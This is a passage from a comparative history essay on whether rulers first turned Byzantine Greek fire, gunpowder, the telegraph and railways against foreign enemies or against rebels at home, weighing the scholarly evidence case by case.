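Emperors also faced dangerous enemies at home in the half-century before the first documented internal use of Greek fire. In 698 a fleet returning from a lost campaign in North Africa proclaimed one of its officers emperor and took Constantinople, and in 715 mutinous troops crossed the sea from Rhodes and deposed another emperor. No record of Greek fire survives from either struggle. Perhaps the emperors had too few loyal crews, or the rebels belonged to the forces that operated the siphons, but the chronicles contain too little detail to tell.

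### Rebel fleets, 727 and 821–823

In 727 the forces of central Greece and the Cyclades islands rebelled against the emperor Leo III, who had held Constantinople against the Arabs nine years earlier. According to Theophanes, they proclaimed a man named Kosmas emperor and sailed for the capital, where they met Leo's fleet on 18 April. Leo's fleet burned the rebel ships with the artificial fire. One rebel commander, Agallianos, jumped into the sea in his armour. The surviving crews went over to Leo, who had Kosmas beheaded.

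Theophanes used two systems for counting years, which differ by one at this point, so some histories give the year as 726. He blamed the revolt on Leo's hostility to religious images, but many modern historians doubt this, since provincial grievances could explain it as well. His account of the fighting is easier to believe, because he detested Leo and had little reason to invent a victory for him. The battle ended the revolt in a day, so the fire probably mattered more here than in any later civil war.

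The rebels had a rival emperor with them, so this was factional use. The same is true of the war of 821–823 between Michael II and Thomas the Slav, an army officer who also had himself crowned. Michael had become emperor only shortly before the revolt. According to Skylitzes, in *A Synopsis of Byzantine History, 811–1057* (English translation 2010), conspirators hid daggers in their cloaks, mingled with the palace clergy and killed the emperor Leo V during a service in December 820. They then put Michael on the throne with his feet still in prison irons. The murder gave Michael control of the central fleet and its Greek fire, which he used against Thomas, who had an army and most of the provincial navy.

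Thomas besieged Constantinople from December 821. In 822 a large fleet from Greece came to join him. Soon after it anchored at Byrida, Michael's ships attacked it, burning many of its ships with Greek fire and capturing most of the others. A well-known picture in the Madrid manuscript of Skylitzes shows the flame leaving a tube in the bow of one of Michael's ships. But Skylitzes wrote more than two centuries after the battle, and the picture dates from the twelfth century, so it is poor evidence for what the equipment of 822 looked like.

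The victory denied Thomas the control of the sea he needed to starve the city, but the war continued, and his army stayed outside the walls until 823. Greek fire kept Michael in power long enough for the Bulgars to help him win. They had attacked Thomas by the time his army left, and Michael's troops later trapped Thomas in a town in Thrace.

Using Greek fire against fellow subjects also weakened the empire's defence, because Michael burned or captured ships that he needed against foreign enemies. *Sudan and the Greater Middle East*, a Russian collection (*Судан и Большой Ближний Восток*), quotes Skylitzes as saying that the whole fleet that normally guarded the Aegean sided with Thomas. When forty ships of Arabs from Spain landed on Crete a few years later, no Byzantine warships met them.

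Later emperors also used Greek fire within the empire. According to Cartwright, Basil II used it alongside the Varangian Guard, a force of northern foreigners, to defeat the usurper Bardas Phokas in 988–989. Foreign guards had no following in the provinces, and a ruler could hope they would have fewer qualms about attacking his subjects.

### How emperors kept control

The clearest statement of Byzantine policy on Greek fire was written nearly three centuries after the weapon appeared. Around 950, the emperor Constantine Porphyrogenitus compiled *De Administrando Imperio* (edited and translated in 1949), a manual for his son Romanos. In it, he told Romanos to refuse foreigners who asked for imperial robes and crowns, marriage into the imperial family, or liquid fire. Romanos was to say that an angel had revealed the fire to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, with orders that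 only Christians should make it, and only in the imperial city. A curse on the altar of the great church threatened anyone who gave it to another nation, including an emperor or a patriarch.

The story about the angel was a diplomatic excuse, since Theophanes credits a Syrian refugee with inventing the fire. The rule that it be made only in the imperial city was more practical, because with all the workshops in Constantinople, the emperor could watch the makers and decide which ships received the liquid.

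The historian Alex Roland argued in 1992 that the weapon was a system, made up of the liquid, the heated container, the pump and the ship that carried them, and that the Byzantines protected the secret by keeping knowledge of the parts separate. A captured operator would have been able to explain how to work the pump but not how to prepare the oil. This fits what sources say about specialist operators, but no surviving document describes such a division, and Roland inferred it largely from how long the secret lasted.

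The raw material also helped the emperors control the weapon. Crude oil loses its most flammable components after it reaches the surface, so Haldon and his co-author Maurice Byrne concluded that the Byzantines must have learned to collect it before those components evaporated. Anyone who wanted to make Greek fire independently needed access to the right seeps as well as the method. The emperors depended on the same supply, and their growing difficulty in reaching the oil regions may help explain why the weapon fades from the record around 1200. By then, the Byzantines themselves may have forgotten how to make it.

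These controls did not protect an emperor from the commander of his own central fleet. In 919 the admiral Romanos Lekapenos sailed that fleet into the palace harbour and took over the government. He sidelined the boy emperor Constantine VII, who later wrote the manual, for the next quarter of a century. Central control had reduced the threat from the provinces but increased the threat from the admiral, an example of the guardianship dilemma.

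### The siphons captured at Mesembria

In November 812 the Bulgar ruler Krum took Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea. Theophanes reports that his men found 36 brass siphons and a large quantity of Greek fire there. No source records that they fired it, although it had no equivalent of the technical locks on nuclear weapons.

Cartwright writes that the Bulgars could not manage to use Greek fire, but this is an inference. The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov has cautiously suggested that they learned the secret at Mesembria. Kokoszko and Leszka argue against him. The siphons were heavy equipment for ships, and the Bulgars had no navy. Without training, they would not have known how hot to make the oil or when to open the valve. They could probably have recognised the main ingredients by sight and smell, but not worked out the proportions. The first possible Bulgar use of the fire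 came between 174 and 203 years after Mesembria, at a siege whose date is uncertain, and even there the attackers may only have carried torches and resin.

The absence of any record of the Bulgars using Greek fire is weak evidence that they lacked the skill, because having no navy would explain it even if they had understood the weapon. It is stronger evidence that modern scholars have struggled to rebuild the device, even with laboratories and written sources. At the least, the Bulgars captured a stock that they could not replace.

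### Foreigners or provincial commanders

Constantine VII's instruction is to keep the secret from foreigners, and no surviving text records that emperors kept it from their own governors. But he also writes in his manual that a military governor took bribes from foreigners and gave them some of the fire, and that a flame from heaven then consumed him as he entered a church. The story warns people inside the empire, and in telling it Constantine assumes that a governor could obtain the liquid.

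By 812 the provincial port of Mesembria held dozens of siphons and enough liquid for the warships stationed there. Around 900 the emperor Leo VI's military manual treated a siphon in the bow as normal equipment for a warship. Provincial crews therefore probably had access to the weapon by the ninth century, even if the capital still made the liquid. It is unknown whether the rebels of 727 had Greek fire. In both revolts the emperor's side used the fire that decided the sea battle, but the rebels may have had siphons and too little liquid for them.

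Having the device did not mean being able to refill it, which suggests that the secrecy worked against both foreign enemies and rebels within the empire, whatever its purpose. A governor who could burn Arab raiders with a shipment from Constantinople could not fight a long war against the city that supplied him. Euphemios, a naval commander in Sicily, posed both dangers when he rebelled against Michael II in the 820s and called in Arab forces from North Africa. Haldon cites an unproven claim that he betrayed the secret of Greek fire to them.

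Keeping production in the capital therefore made sense even for an emperor worried only about foreign enemies, so it does not show that he feared his governors. The order of events favours the outward-first hypothesis, since Greek fire appeared during a war with the Arabs and was first used to burn their ships. It is weaker evidence of what emperors preferred, because Constantine IV, the emperor in the 670s, had to respond to an invading fleet.

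### The five facts for Greek fire

- **First use:** between about 672 and 678, against an Arab fleet.
- **First internal use:** 18 April 727, against the fleet of a rival emperor. This was factional use.
- **Gap:** 49 to 55 years, depending on the date of first use. An undocumented use in 698 or 715 would shorten it.
- **Control:** the emperor, through workshops in Constantinople and the central fleet, with some stocks in provincial ports by 812.
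- **People needed:** a few trained operators for each siphon, but about a hundred oarsmen to bring it within range, and thousands of men for a fleet. The number of people who made the liquid is unknown and was probably small.

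## Gunpowder in China, Europe and Japan

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. Chinese alchemists had discovered it by the ninth century, Europeans learned to make it in the thirteenth, and Portuguese traders brought finished guns to Japan in 1543. No government kept it secret for centuries the way the Byzantines had kept Greek fire. Peifer describes in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* how letters, woodcuts and travelling craftsmen spread the recipe and gun-making skills across Europe.

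The first targets of gunpowder weapons differed by region. Historians disagree about gunpowder's later political effects, especially about the theory that cannon allowed European kings to breach their nobles' castles and build centralised states. If that theory is right, gunpowder mattered most inside political communities, even where rulers had first used it against foreigners.

### China from the fall of the Tang to the Ming

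The first recorded use of gunpowder in war may have been in a fight between Chinese commanders. In 904, three years before the Tang dynasty fell, troops of the warlord Yang Xingmi besieged Yuzhang, now Nanchang. According to a history written about a century later, one of his officers had his men launch "flying fire", which burned a city gate. A military writer of the next dynasty explained that the term meant fire bombs and fire arrows. These may have contained gunpowder, but the description fits burning oil equally well. If it was gunpowder, its first recorded use was factional, because Yang and the city's defenders both nominally served the Tang emperor.

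The Song dynasty, which took power in 960, faced strong enemies to the north. Its founder, a general who had seized the throne in a coup, weakened the other generals. Yet the best-documented uses of gunpowder under his successors were against foreigners. When the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, besieged the capital, Kaifeng, in 1126, the defenders threw gunpowder bombs at them. The Jurchen learned to make similar bombs, and by 1232 they were using them against the Mongols.

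Guns, which use the explosion to drive a projectile out of a metal tube, came later. According to the official history of the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty that had conquered China by 1279, Kublai Khan's troops fought a rebel Mongol prince, Nayan, in 1287–88 with weapons that were probably hand-held guns. The text's word for the weapon is ambiguous, but archaeologists have found a bronze gun of about that date near the battlefields.

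By the mid-fourteenth century, Yuan rule was collapsing and several rebel leaders were fighting over the Yangtze valley. One of them, Zhu Yuanzhang, fought the fleet of his rival Chen Youliang on Lake Poyang in 1363. Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's History* calls the battle the first documented use of firearms in fighting between ships, and reports that the historian Tonio Andrade accepts an estimate of half a million participants. Fire bombs and fire ships did much more damage to Chen's fleet than the guns, which did not decide the battle. When Zhu's army besieged another rival in Suzhou in 1366–67, its guns could not bring down the walls, and the city fell only after its defenders had begun to starve.

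Guns still helped Zhu to found the Ming dynasty in 1368. An article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare credits his gunners with helping to defeat his Chinese rivals, drive out the Mongols and then extend China's borders. Kalyvas's test is whether the two sides shared a ruler when the fighting began. Zhu and his rivals had all lived under Yuan rule, so by that test even his war on the Yuan court was factional use. The Ming then used their guns against outsiders, fighting an army with war elephants in the south-west in 1388 and Oirat Mongols in 1414.

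Early Ming policy was to give guns to 10 per cent of the infantry. According to a review of Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* in Times Higher Education, the share had risen to 30 per cent by the last third of the fifteenth century, a level that European armies did not reach until the middle of the sixteenth century. The Yongle emperor, who had overthrown his nephew in 1402, put many of the gunners in a special division at the capital, where he could watch them.

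Guns therefore helped found a powerful Chinese state, though they broke few city walls. Andrade argues that Chinese city walls, which had cores of rammed earth, were so thick that early gunners had little reason to fire at them and mostly aimed at people. European walls were thinner, and historians have based a theory of the state on what guns did to them.

### The castle-and-cannon thesis

The first targets of gunpowder weapons in Europe were mostly foreign. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, reports that the English took some kind of gunpowder weapon on their 1327 campaign against the Scots. English kings claimed to be Scotland's overlords, but the Scots had their own king and government, so this was external use. Rogers also reports that German knights used guns at the siege of Cividale in northern Italy in 1331. The attackers may have been lords from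 the surrounding region, which would make the siege a local power struggle. In a clearer factional case, rebels from Ghent used light guns on carts in 1382 to help defeat their own ruler, the Count of Flanders, outside Bruges.

The castle-and-cannon thesis concerns the next century. In the early 1300s, a king often could not afford to discipline a lord who had a good castle. Rogers quotes the French writer Pierre Dubois, who thought that a castle could hardly fall within a year and that taking it cost more than it was worth. The thesis, which Rogers defends, is that cannon changed this in four steps:

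1. Siege guns became able to break castle walls in days or weeks.
2. Only the governments of large states could afford many of them. By 1442, the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and similar equipment.
3. Nobles and small states lost their refuge. The Florentine historian Guicciardini wrote that "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it".
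4. Kings collected more taxes from the lands they now controlled and bought more guns with the money. By one estimate, tax revenue per head in Western Europe doubled in real terms between 1450 and 1500.

In Europe, guns took a century to become effective against walls. Early gunners mostly fired over the walls to wreck the houses behind them, and garrisons usually surrendered only when their food ran out. Rogers dates the decisive improvements to between 1400 and 1430, when gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from at most about one and a half times the ball's diameter to at least three times. The expanding gas then pushed the ball for longer, so it left the gun faster. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a ball that travels 20 per cent faster hits with 44 per cent more energy. The longer push also meant that somewhat more gas could escape around the ball without spoiling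 the shot, so gunners no longer needed to seal each ball in place with wet mud and wait for it to dry.

Powder-makers meanwhile learned to mix the ingredients wet and dry them into grains. This "corned" powder burned faster, its ingredients did not separate in transport, and some gunners claimed it was three times as powerful. A change in smelting made iron cheaper, which helped reduce the price of cannon by about a third. These improvements shortened sieges. Harfleur, a port in Normandy, held out against the English for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French after a seventeen-day bombardment in 1449.

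The second step, about cost, is weaker. Early guns were cheap. In 1353 a small gun cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald, a large mounted crossbow. Only a train of heavy guns, with its powder, wagons, diggers and gunners, cost more than most lords could afford, and a few great lords could pay even for that.

### France under Charles VII

Charles VII, king from 1422 to 1461, is the obvious test case because he had both an excellent artillery train and rebellious nobles. The brothers Jean and Gaspard Bureau took charge of his finances and guns from around 1440. They surrounded towns with trenches and earth-covered gun positions so their crews could fire safely. Rogers admires these methods but thinks the improved guns mattered more, since the English had already used similar trenches at Harfleur in 1415.

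In 1449 and 1450, Charles retook Normandy. After a sixteen-day siege, almost the whole wall of Bayeux was down. A contemporary English list names a hundred strongholds lost to the French in 1450. It includes Rouen, but Rouen did not fall to guns alone, because the townspeople rose against the English garrison and let the French in. The campaign is strong evidence that cannon could take walled towns quickly. But the main opponents were English garrisons, so it provides little evidence about whether cannon broke the power of French nobles.

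Charles's conflicts with his own nobles went differently. In 1440 the Duke of Bourbon, the Duke of Alençon and the king's own son Louis led a revolt known as the Praguerie. Charles's army took towns in their lands, and the leaders submitted by July, but he also offered generous terms, and few other nobles had joined them. In 1455 he sent an army against the Count of Armagnac, whose fortresses soon surrendered. When Alençon plotted with the English, royal officers simply arrested him in 1456. From 1445 Charles also had a standing army, which would have alarmed a rebel lord even without cannon.

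When Charles died, his son Louis XI inherited the army and the guns. In 1465 a league of great nobles fought Louis to a draw near Paris and forced him to give up Normandy and other lands for a time. This is evidence that cannon had not ended the independence of great nobles by 1450. One reason the league succeeded is that the heir to the Duke of Burgundy belonged to it and had guns of his own.

Burgundy is the most awkward case for the second step of the thesis. Its dukes held much of their land as vassals of the French king, yet by Rogers's account they had the most powerful artillery in the region in the 1430s, before Charles caught up. Peifer writes that they consolidated their hold on Flanders with siege trains that few rebellious towns could match. So guns helped the dukes control their subjects there, but the dukes were vassals whom the French king could not easily control.

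### England and the Wars of the Roses

English kings used cannon against rebels well before the Wars of the Roses, in which the houses of Lancaster and York fought for the throne in the second half of the fifteenth century. When the Earl of Northumberland rebelled in 1405, Henry IV's gunners fired on his castle at Warkworth, which surrendered after seven shots.

The best-known siege of the later wars took place in 1464 at Bamburgh, a castle on the north-east coast that supporters of Lancaster still held against the Yorkist king, Edward IV. Edward's army brought great guns named Newcastle, London and Dijon. Heralds told the garrison that the king wanted the castle undamaged and would behead one defender for each shot the besiegers had to fire at it. The guns then knocked pieces of the walls into the sea, and the castle fell.

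Bamburgh supports only the first step of the thesis. Battles in open fields, such as Towton and Bosworth, decided who ruled England. Few English lords tried to wait out the wars in their castles, so cannon could hardly have deprived them of an important refuge. Kings also had no monopoly on guns. In 1460, when Lancastrians in the Tower of London fired on the city, Yorkists and Londoners fired back with heavy guns from across the Thames.

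*Royal and Urban Gunpowder Weapons in Late Medieval England* (Spencer, 2019) finds that the crown and the towns often acquired guns in response to external threats. The garrison of Calais, an English possession on the French coast, often added guns in periods of tension, such as 1385–86, 1436 and 1450–51. Many towns bought guns in the 1450s and 1480s, when they feared attack.

This fits the outward-first hypothesis well for Calais, but less clearly for the towns, because a threat from outside a town can come from inside the kingdom. French raiders and rival English armies were both active in the 1450s, and the 1480s brought another struggle for the throne. A town council that bought a gun in those years may have feared both French and English attackers.

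Kings also wanted large guns for prestige. Spencer describes how the guns could impress foreign rulers, as on Edward IV's expedition to France in 1475, or rebels, as during the Cornish rising of 1497. Henry VII had raised an army to invade Scotland that year, but within weeks he turned part of it against the Cornish, who were marching on London.

### The case against the thesis

Critics accept that cannon broke down walls but doubt that they created the early modern state. *Early modern military technology* (DeVries 1992), a survey of research on early guns, recounts the wider debate over a "military revolution", which Michael Roberts began in 1955 and Geoffrey Parker revived in 1988. DeVries had questioned Parker's chronology and technological determinism in a 1990 review with Bert Hall, and in 1998 he argued that guns should not get the main credit for the early modern state.

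Several critics argue that political and economic change drove military change, rather than the reverse. In DeVries's summary, Jeremy Black holds that the rise of absolute monarchies caused military change, and dates any real military revolution to after 1660. John Lynn attributes the growth of the French army in the seventeenth century to a larger economy and population and to the ruling family's ambitions. Peifer points out that some governments were already paying for standing forces before guns changed the battlefield, and calls the connection between technology and the modern state "indirect and gradual".

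Another objection is that kings were not the only owners of guns. In Germany and Italy, free cities acquired cannon before most monarchs did, mainly for defence. Spencer finds that kings, nobles and townspeople in England all spent large sums on guns. If the king's rivals could buy guns too, guns favoured him only if he could outspend them, and a king with an effective tax system already had an advantage over them.

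Finally, the attackers' advantage did not last. Italian engineers designed low, thick walls with projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along every approach. Rogers, who thinks cannon did transform politics, limits their superiority to about a century, from the 1420s–1440s to the 1520s–1540s. After that, a strong fortress could again hold out for months. The new fortifications helped rebels as well as kings. In 1573 the Dutch town of Alkmaar, which had begun to build bastions, survived a siege by the army of its own sovereign, Philip II of Spain.

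These objections do not refute the thesis entirely. Walls remained weak against cannon for a century, long enough for France to absorb Normandy and Gascony, and for Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain to take the Muslim kingdom of Granada in ten years with some 180 guns. But these were mainly conquests from other rulers. There is better evidence that cannon helped strong states conquer their neighbours than that they helped kings defeat their own nobles.

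### Japan as a natural experiment

European evidence cannot easily show whether guns produced strong governments or strong governments produced useful guns, because the two developed together. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) tries to separate these explanations by examining Japan, where developed guns arrived all at once in 1543. Japan was then in the Sengoku, or Warring States, period (roughly 1477 to 1600), when regional lords called daimyo fought one another for land.

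Morillo argues that sixteenth-century Japan and Europe shared the other conditions that could explain the growth of armies and governments: many competing powers, frequent wars that weaker powers might not survive, growing economies and ruling classes of warriors. The main difference was when gunpowder came into use. If guns caused the growth, it should appear in Japan only after guns arrived in 1543, and probably decades after, because they spread slowly. If stronger government came first, the growth should be visible earlier.

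He finds that they were. By 1491 the lord Hōjō Sōun was administering conquered land directly and using its income to pay for his army. Around 1481 another lord, Asakura Toshikage, advised that a sword worth 10,000 cash cannot beat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each. Such lords recruited villagers as foot soldiers, moved their warriors from country estates into castle towns and punished men who left the ranks to win glory alone.

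Armies also grew before muskets became significant on battlefields in the early 1560s. Forces in the Ōnin War of 1467–77 numbered between 1,000 and 5,000 men, but by the 1540s and 1550s a single domain could field 10,000 or more. When muskets spread, powerful lords bought them or had them made, and gave them to infantry who were already used to obeying orders. Cannon, which are central to the European thesis, had little influence. The first Japanese castle built to resist gunpowder weapons dates from 1576, when most of the military changes were already under way. Morillo concludes that "in Japan, better government preceded guns", and suggests that the same was true of Europe.

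The comparison shows persuasively that Japanese lords did not need guns to build effective governments or large infantry armies. It is weaker on what came later, because muskets may still have helped a few lords defeat the rest after 1570, even if they had not made those lords strong in the first place. Some of the evidence also dates from after the first guns arrived, such as the figure of 10,000 men for the Hōjō army, which comes from 1559, sixteen years later. Two regions are also a small sample from which to infer what would have happened in a Europe without cannon.

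Morillo's method also affects how to classify the first uses, because he treats the domains as independent states and compares Japan to Europe as a whole rather than to France. On that view, a lord's army that fired muskets at another lord's army was using them externally. But the lords shared an emperor and, until 1573, a shogun, or military ruler, though the shogun's authority had largely collapsed during the Ōnin War. A historian who thinks these shared rulers still made Japan one political community would call the same use factional.

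Japanese guns were soon in use within a single domain. In 1563–64, Tokugawa Ieyasu, who later founded Japan's last line of shoguns, faced a revolt in his own province by Buddhist leagues and some of his vassals, who had muskets. Japan first used guns against a major foreign target in 1592, when its armies invaded Korea. Noordam notes that this war convinced many Chinese of the value of the harquebus, the type of musket the Japanese carried. The invasion came almost half a century after Japan acquired guns, but the delay is weak evidence that the lords preferred domestic targets, because they had no foreign war to fight in the meantime.

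### Disarmament under Hideyoshi

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the most powerful lord in Japan, ordered the confiscation of farmers' swords, bows, spears and firearms. His stated reasons were that armed farmers might refuse to pay their taxes and revolt, and that the metal would make nails and clamps for a great statue of the Buddha, which would benefit the farmers in this life and the next.

Only the first reason explains the timing. Hideyoshi had nearly won the civil wars, although his last major rival did not surrender until 1590, and the armed villagers who had filled the lords' armies had become a danger to him. He kept guns for his own forces rather than trying to abolish them, and used them in Korea four years after the edict. By restricting who could have weapons, the edict made it harder for anyone else to rise as he had.

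Enforcement was incomplete. Officials collected mostly swords and daggers, and under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, many villagers kept guns to drive animals off their crops. Popular accounts in which Japan "gave up the gun" are therefore misleading. Morillo notes that military technology nearly stopped developing, and attributes this to the end of competition among the lords. The Tokugawa held together a federation of domains that no longer fought each other, and their rulers wanted stability more than better weapons.

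### The five facts for each region

| | China | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First use** | 904, if "flying fire" was gunpowder | 1327, by the English against the Scots | Possibly 1549, in an attack on a castle in southern Kyushu |
| **First internal use** | 904 on the same reading; for guns, probably 1287–88, against a rebel prince | 1382 at the latest, by rebels from Ghent; possibly 1331 at Cividale | Same as first use if Japan was one political community; otherwise by 1563–64 |
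| **Gap** | Zero if the report of 904 is right | 55 years at most | Zero, or about 15 years if the domains were separate states |
| **Control** | Rival warlords, then the Song, Yuan and Ming armies | Kings, dukes, nobles and towns | Regional lords and some Buddhist leagues; mainly lords after 1588 |
| **People needed** | One for a hand-held gun, thousands for an army | A small crew for each cannon, with many carters, diggers and powder-makers for a siege | One for a musket, but hundreds of drilled infantry to use muskets well |

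## The telegraph and the railway

Railways and telegraphs cannot hurt an opponent by themselves, and most people used them to travel, move goods or send news. They helped governments facing a revolt act quickly and coordinate their forces. Ministers could hear of a rising within hours and have soldiers there the next day, while the rebels still depended on messengers and the post. But merchants, reformers and strikers used many of the same lines, so railways and telegraphs are also useful cases for examining whether wide access to a technology weakens the state's control over it.

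### Chappe's signalling towers

The French engineer Claude Chappe tested his early devices in Paris during the Revolution. In September 1792 a crowd destroyed one of them, convinced it was part of a plot to communicate with Louis XVI. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, describes the system Chappe eventually built as a chain of stations 8 to 10 kilometres apart, on hills, towers and church belfries, where operators watched the neighbouring stations through telescopes.

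Each station had a beam about 4.6 metres long mounted above it, with a shorter arm hinged at each end. The arms moved in steps of 45 degrees, and each had seven positions that an observer could reliably tell apart. The beam could be upright or level, which allowed 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 signals. Six of these controlled traffic on the line and 92 carried messages. The codebook had 92 pages with 92 entries on each, so two signals, one for the page and one for the entry, could send any of 8,464 words and phrases. Chappe's original ten-signal code would have needed almost four signals for each entry.

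To pass on a signal, an operator set his beam at a slant and copied the arm positions of the previous station. He checked that the next station had copied him correctly, then turned the beam upright or level to confirm. In good weather, a signal crossed the 22 stations between Paris and Lille in about half a minute, but the system could not work in darkness or fog.

The design suited a central government. A message from Paris took priority over an equally urgent message to Paris. Operators did not know the code, and Hauber notes in *Komplott und Kommunikation* that only the telegraph directors in the most important cities held codebooks. Only senior officials, chiefly the prefects who governed the departments, could send messages. The government therefore had to trust only a few people with its secrets, but it needed every operator to do his job. Field points out that one drunken or careless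 operator could shut down a line of 85 stations.

### From war news to the coup of Brumaire

France was at war with a coalition of European monarchies when its revolutionary assembly, the Convention, paid for a decisive trial of the telegraph. On 12 July 1793, messages travelled 26 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to Theatrum Belli's *17 juillet 1794 debut des transmissions operationnelles*. Three weeks later, the Committee of Public Safety, which directed the war, ordered the first line, from Paris to Lille, near the northern front.

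Theatrum Belli dates the first operational messages to 17 July 1794. TheArticle's *How the mechanical telegraph shaped the history of France* puts the opening in mid-August and says the first news was the recapture of Condé, a fortress town on the northern border. Other histories say it was the recapture of Le Quesnoy, which the French retook about two weeks before Condé. In either case the news concerned foreign armies, so the telegraph's first use was external.

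A faction then used the telegraph in November 1799, when Napoleon Bonaparte and his allies overthrew the Directory, France's five-man executive, in the coup of 18 Brumaire. Provincial officials were told by telegraph that the legislature had moved to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, that Bonaparte commanded the troops in the capital, and that all was quiet. Soldiers decided the coup by clearing the legislature's meeting hall the next day, but the telegraph gave provincial officials the plotters' version before anyone could bring them another by road.

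Napoleon then expanded the network, mainly for war. ETHW's *France Builds Visual Telegraph* reports that he proposed a line across the English Channel to prepare for an invasion. Hauber notes that until 1814, lines ran as far as Amsterdam, Mainz and Venice, while much of France had none.

In March 1815 Napoleon returned from exile and marched on Paris. Under an order of 14 March, telegraph staff were to keep the lines working as long as possible and destroy stations only when they could no longer defend them. On 20 March, the day Napoleon entered the capital, the telegraph administration promised him that it would repair the lines. Two days later, officials in Lyon posted a notice with the dispatch announcing his arrival in Paris. Louis XVIII lost the network to Napoleon within a week because its staff obeyed whoever held Paris.

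### Revolts in Lyon and the law of 1837

Internal security became an important use of the telegraph only after 1815, under kings who feared conspiracies. Hauber studies Lyon, the second-largest city in France, where post from Paris took three days and a telegraph message took a few hours.

Faster communication did not always give the government better information. In June 1817, after a disastrous harvest, food riots broke out near Lyon, and the prefect took them for a political plot. In July and August, officials in the city sent Paris 46 telegraph messages about the supposed conspiracy. The investigation produced little, and the government transferred the prefect and the military governor. The prefect had also left his suspicions out of his first messages, probably to keep some freedom of action.

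In November 1831 Lyon's silk weavers revolted over their wages and drove the army out of the city. Bad weather, not the weavers, kept any telegraph message from reaching Paris for several days after 22 November. Alphonse Foy, the head of the telegraph service, used the episode to win support for a second route through Bordeaux, which cost 380,000 francs. When the weavers revolted again in April 1834, they destroyed the city's telegraph station. Temporary stations outside Lyon sent 17 messages while the army retook the city, compared with four in 1831.

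Adrien de Gasparin was the prefect during that second rising. By January 1837 he was interior minister, and he asked parliament to give the state a monopoly on telegraph lines. He argued that recent revolts had failed partly because the rebels could not communicate over long distances. Legislators feared that rebels would build their own lines or take over existing ones.

They also had commercial cases in mind. The businessman Alexandre Ferrier had tried to set up a private line from Paris to Rouen, which Field says carried stock exchange prices. In Bordeaux, speculators bribed state operators to get the same kind of news early. Field dates the scandal to 1834, but Hauber says such cases began in 1836.

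Mayer's 1851 survey, *Notice sur la télégraphie électrique en général*, prints the resulting law of 2 May 1837. Under it, anyone who sent signals from one place to another without permission, "by telegraph machines or by any other means", faced a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. The court would also order the equipment destroyed.

There was little evidence that rebels would use the telegraph to send messages. Hauber thinks the weavers destroyed telegraph stations on purpose but lacked the technical means to send messages with them. The known private users wanted market prices. Rebels had therefore built no network of their own when Parliament passed the ban, and no one can tell whether they would have built one without it.

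### Soldiers on trains

British governments used railways against unrest long before any country used them on a large scale in a war between states. In August 1842 strikes against wage cuts spread through the industrial north of England. Many strikers supported Chartism, a mass movement that demanded the vote for all men. The government sent troops from London to Manchester by train. Two years later the army's quartermaster-general, Sir Willoughby Gordon, told a parliamentary committee that a battalion of 1,000 men could make the journey in nine hours and arrive almost fresh, while marching would take seventeen days. He thought that without railways the army could not have done a tenth of its work in 1842.

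Speed mattered because the army was small and most police forces were weak. A battalion that could reach Manchester overnight could deter a riot there without a barracks in the town. According to the Peel Web, railway companies were eager to help. They offered stations as barracks, many of their managers were retired army officers, and their workers often served as special constables, or temporary police.

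In 1846 Prussia moved some 12,000 men, with horses and guns, towards Kraków on two railway lines after Polish insurgents seized the city. Kraków was nominally an independent republic under the protection of Prussia, Austria and Russia. Its people were not Prussian subjects, so this was external use, but against a rebellion rather than a rival state's army. Prussia also ruled many Poles and did not want the revolt to spread to them. In June 1848 trains brought provincial National Guards to Paris to help crush a workers' rising, which was a clear case of internal coercion.

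Railways first carried large numbers of troops in a war between states in 1859, when France and the Italian kingdom of Sardinia fought Austria. In about three months French railways carried some 600,000 men, nearly 230,000 of them towards the Italian front. Armies had used railways in wartime before, notably at Balaklava in the Crimea in 1855, but that short line mainly carried supplies.

The seventeen years between 1842 and 1859 seem to fit the hypothesis that rulers use new technologies inward first, but the gap may also have other causes. Britain fought no European power between 1815 and 1854, so its government had no chance to use railways in such a war. Trains also need track, and companies built the early lines between towns in their own countries, which made domestic use easier whatever rulers preferred. The dates do show that a government can use a civilian network against its own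 people years before the network's military value is tested in a foreign war.

### Control of the electric telegraph

Electric telegraphs sent signals along a wire and worked at night and in fog. In Britain private companies built them, mostly beside railways. London Museum's *How the telegraph took off in Victorian London* estimates that 1,600 kilometres of railway had telegraph wires in 1848, while the Peel Web estimates the network at 1,800 miles, or about 2,900 kilometres.

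The UK Parliament's *Electric Telegraph Company's Act 1846* created the main telegraph company. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, the Act allowed the home secretary to take over the company's telegraphs for a week during civil unrest, or longer if necessary. The government used this power in April 1848, when the Chartists planned to bring a huge petition to Parliament from a rally in south London. In an account reproduced in Past Tense's *10th April 1848 the Chartists vs the state* (2018), the historian John Saville writes that public alarm rose sharply when the Chartist Convention met in London on 4 April. Revolution had broken out in Paris six weeks earlier. For the day of the rally, the government assembled several thousand soldiers, about 4,000 police and tens of thousands of special constables.

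Grace's Guide says the seizure was meant to obstruct Chartist communications, but the Peel Web says the Chartists either could not or did not use the telegraph. If so, the seizure cut off few of their messages, and it probably helped mainly by keeping the wires free for official orders and slowing the spread of rumours. The historian F. C. Mather, whom the Peel Web quotes, emphasises that the telegraph gave ministers more control over local magistrates, so officials suppressed disorder more uniformly.

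Private ownership made it expensive for the government to seize the telegraph. On 28 July 1848 an MP asked whether the government could stop people from spreading false news by telegraph. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the home secretary, Sir George Grey, replied that he could seize the whole system by warrant, but only at considerable expense. Mayer explains that the government had to compensate the telegraph company based on its average weekly profit. This discouraged casual use of the power but would hardly have stopped a frightened government.

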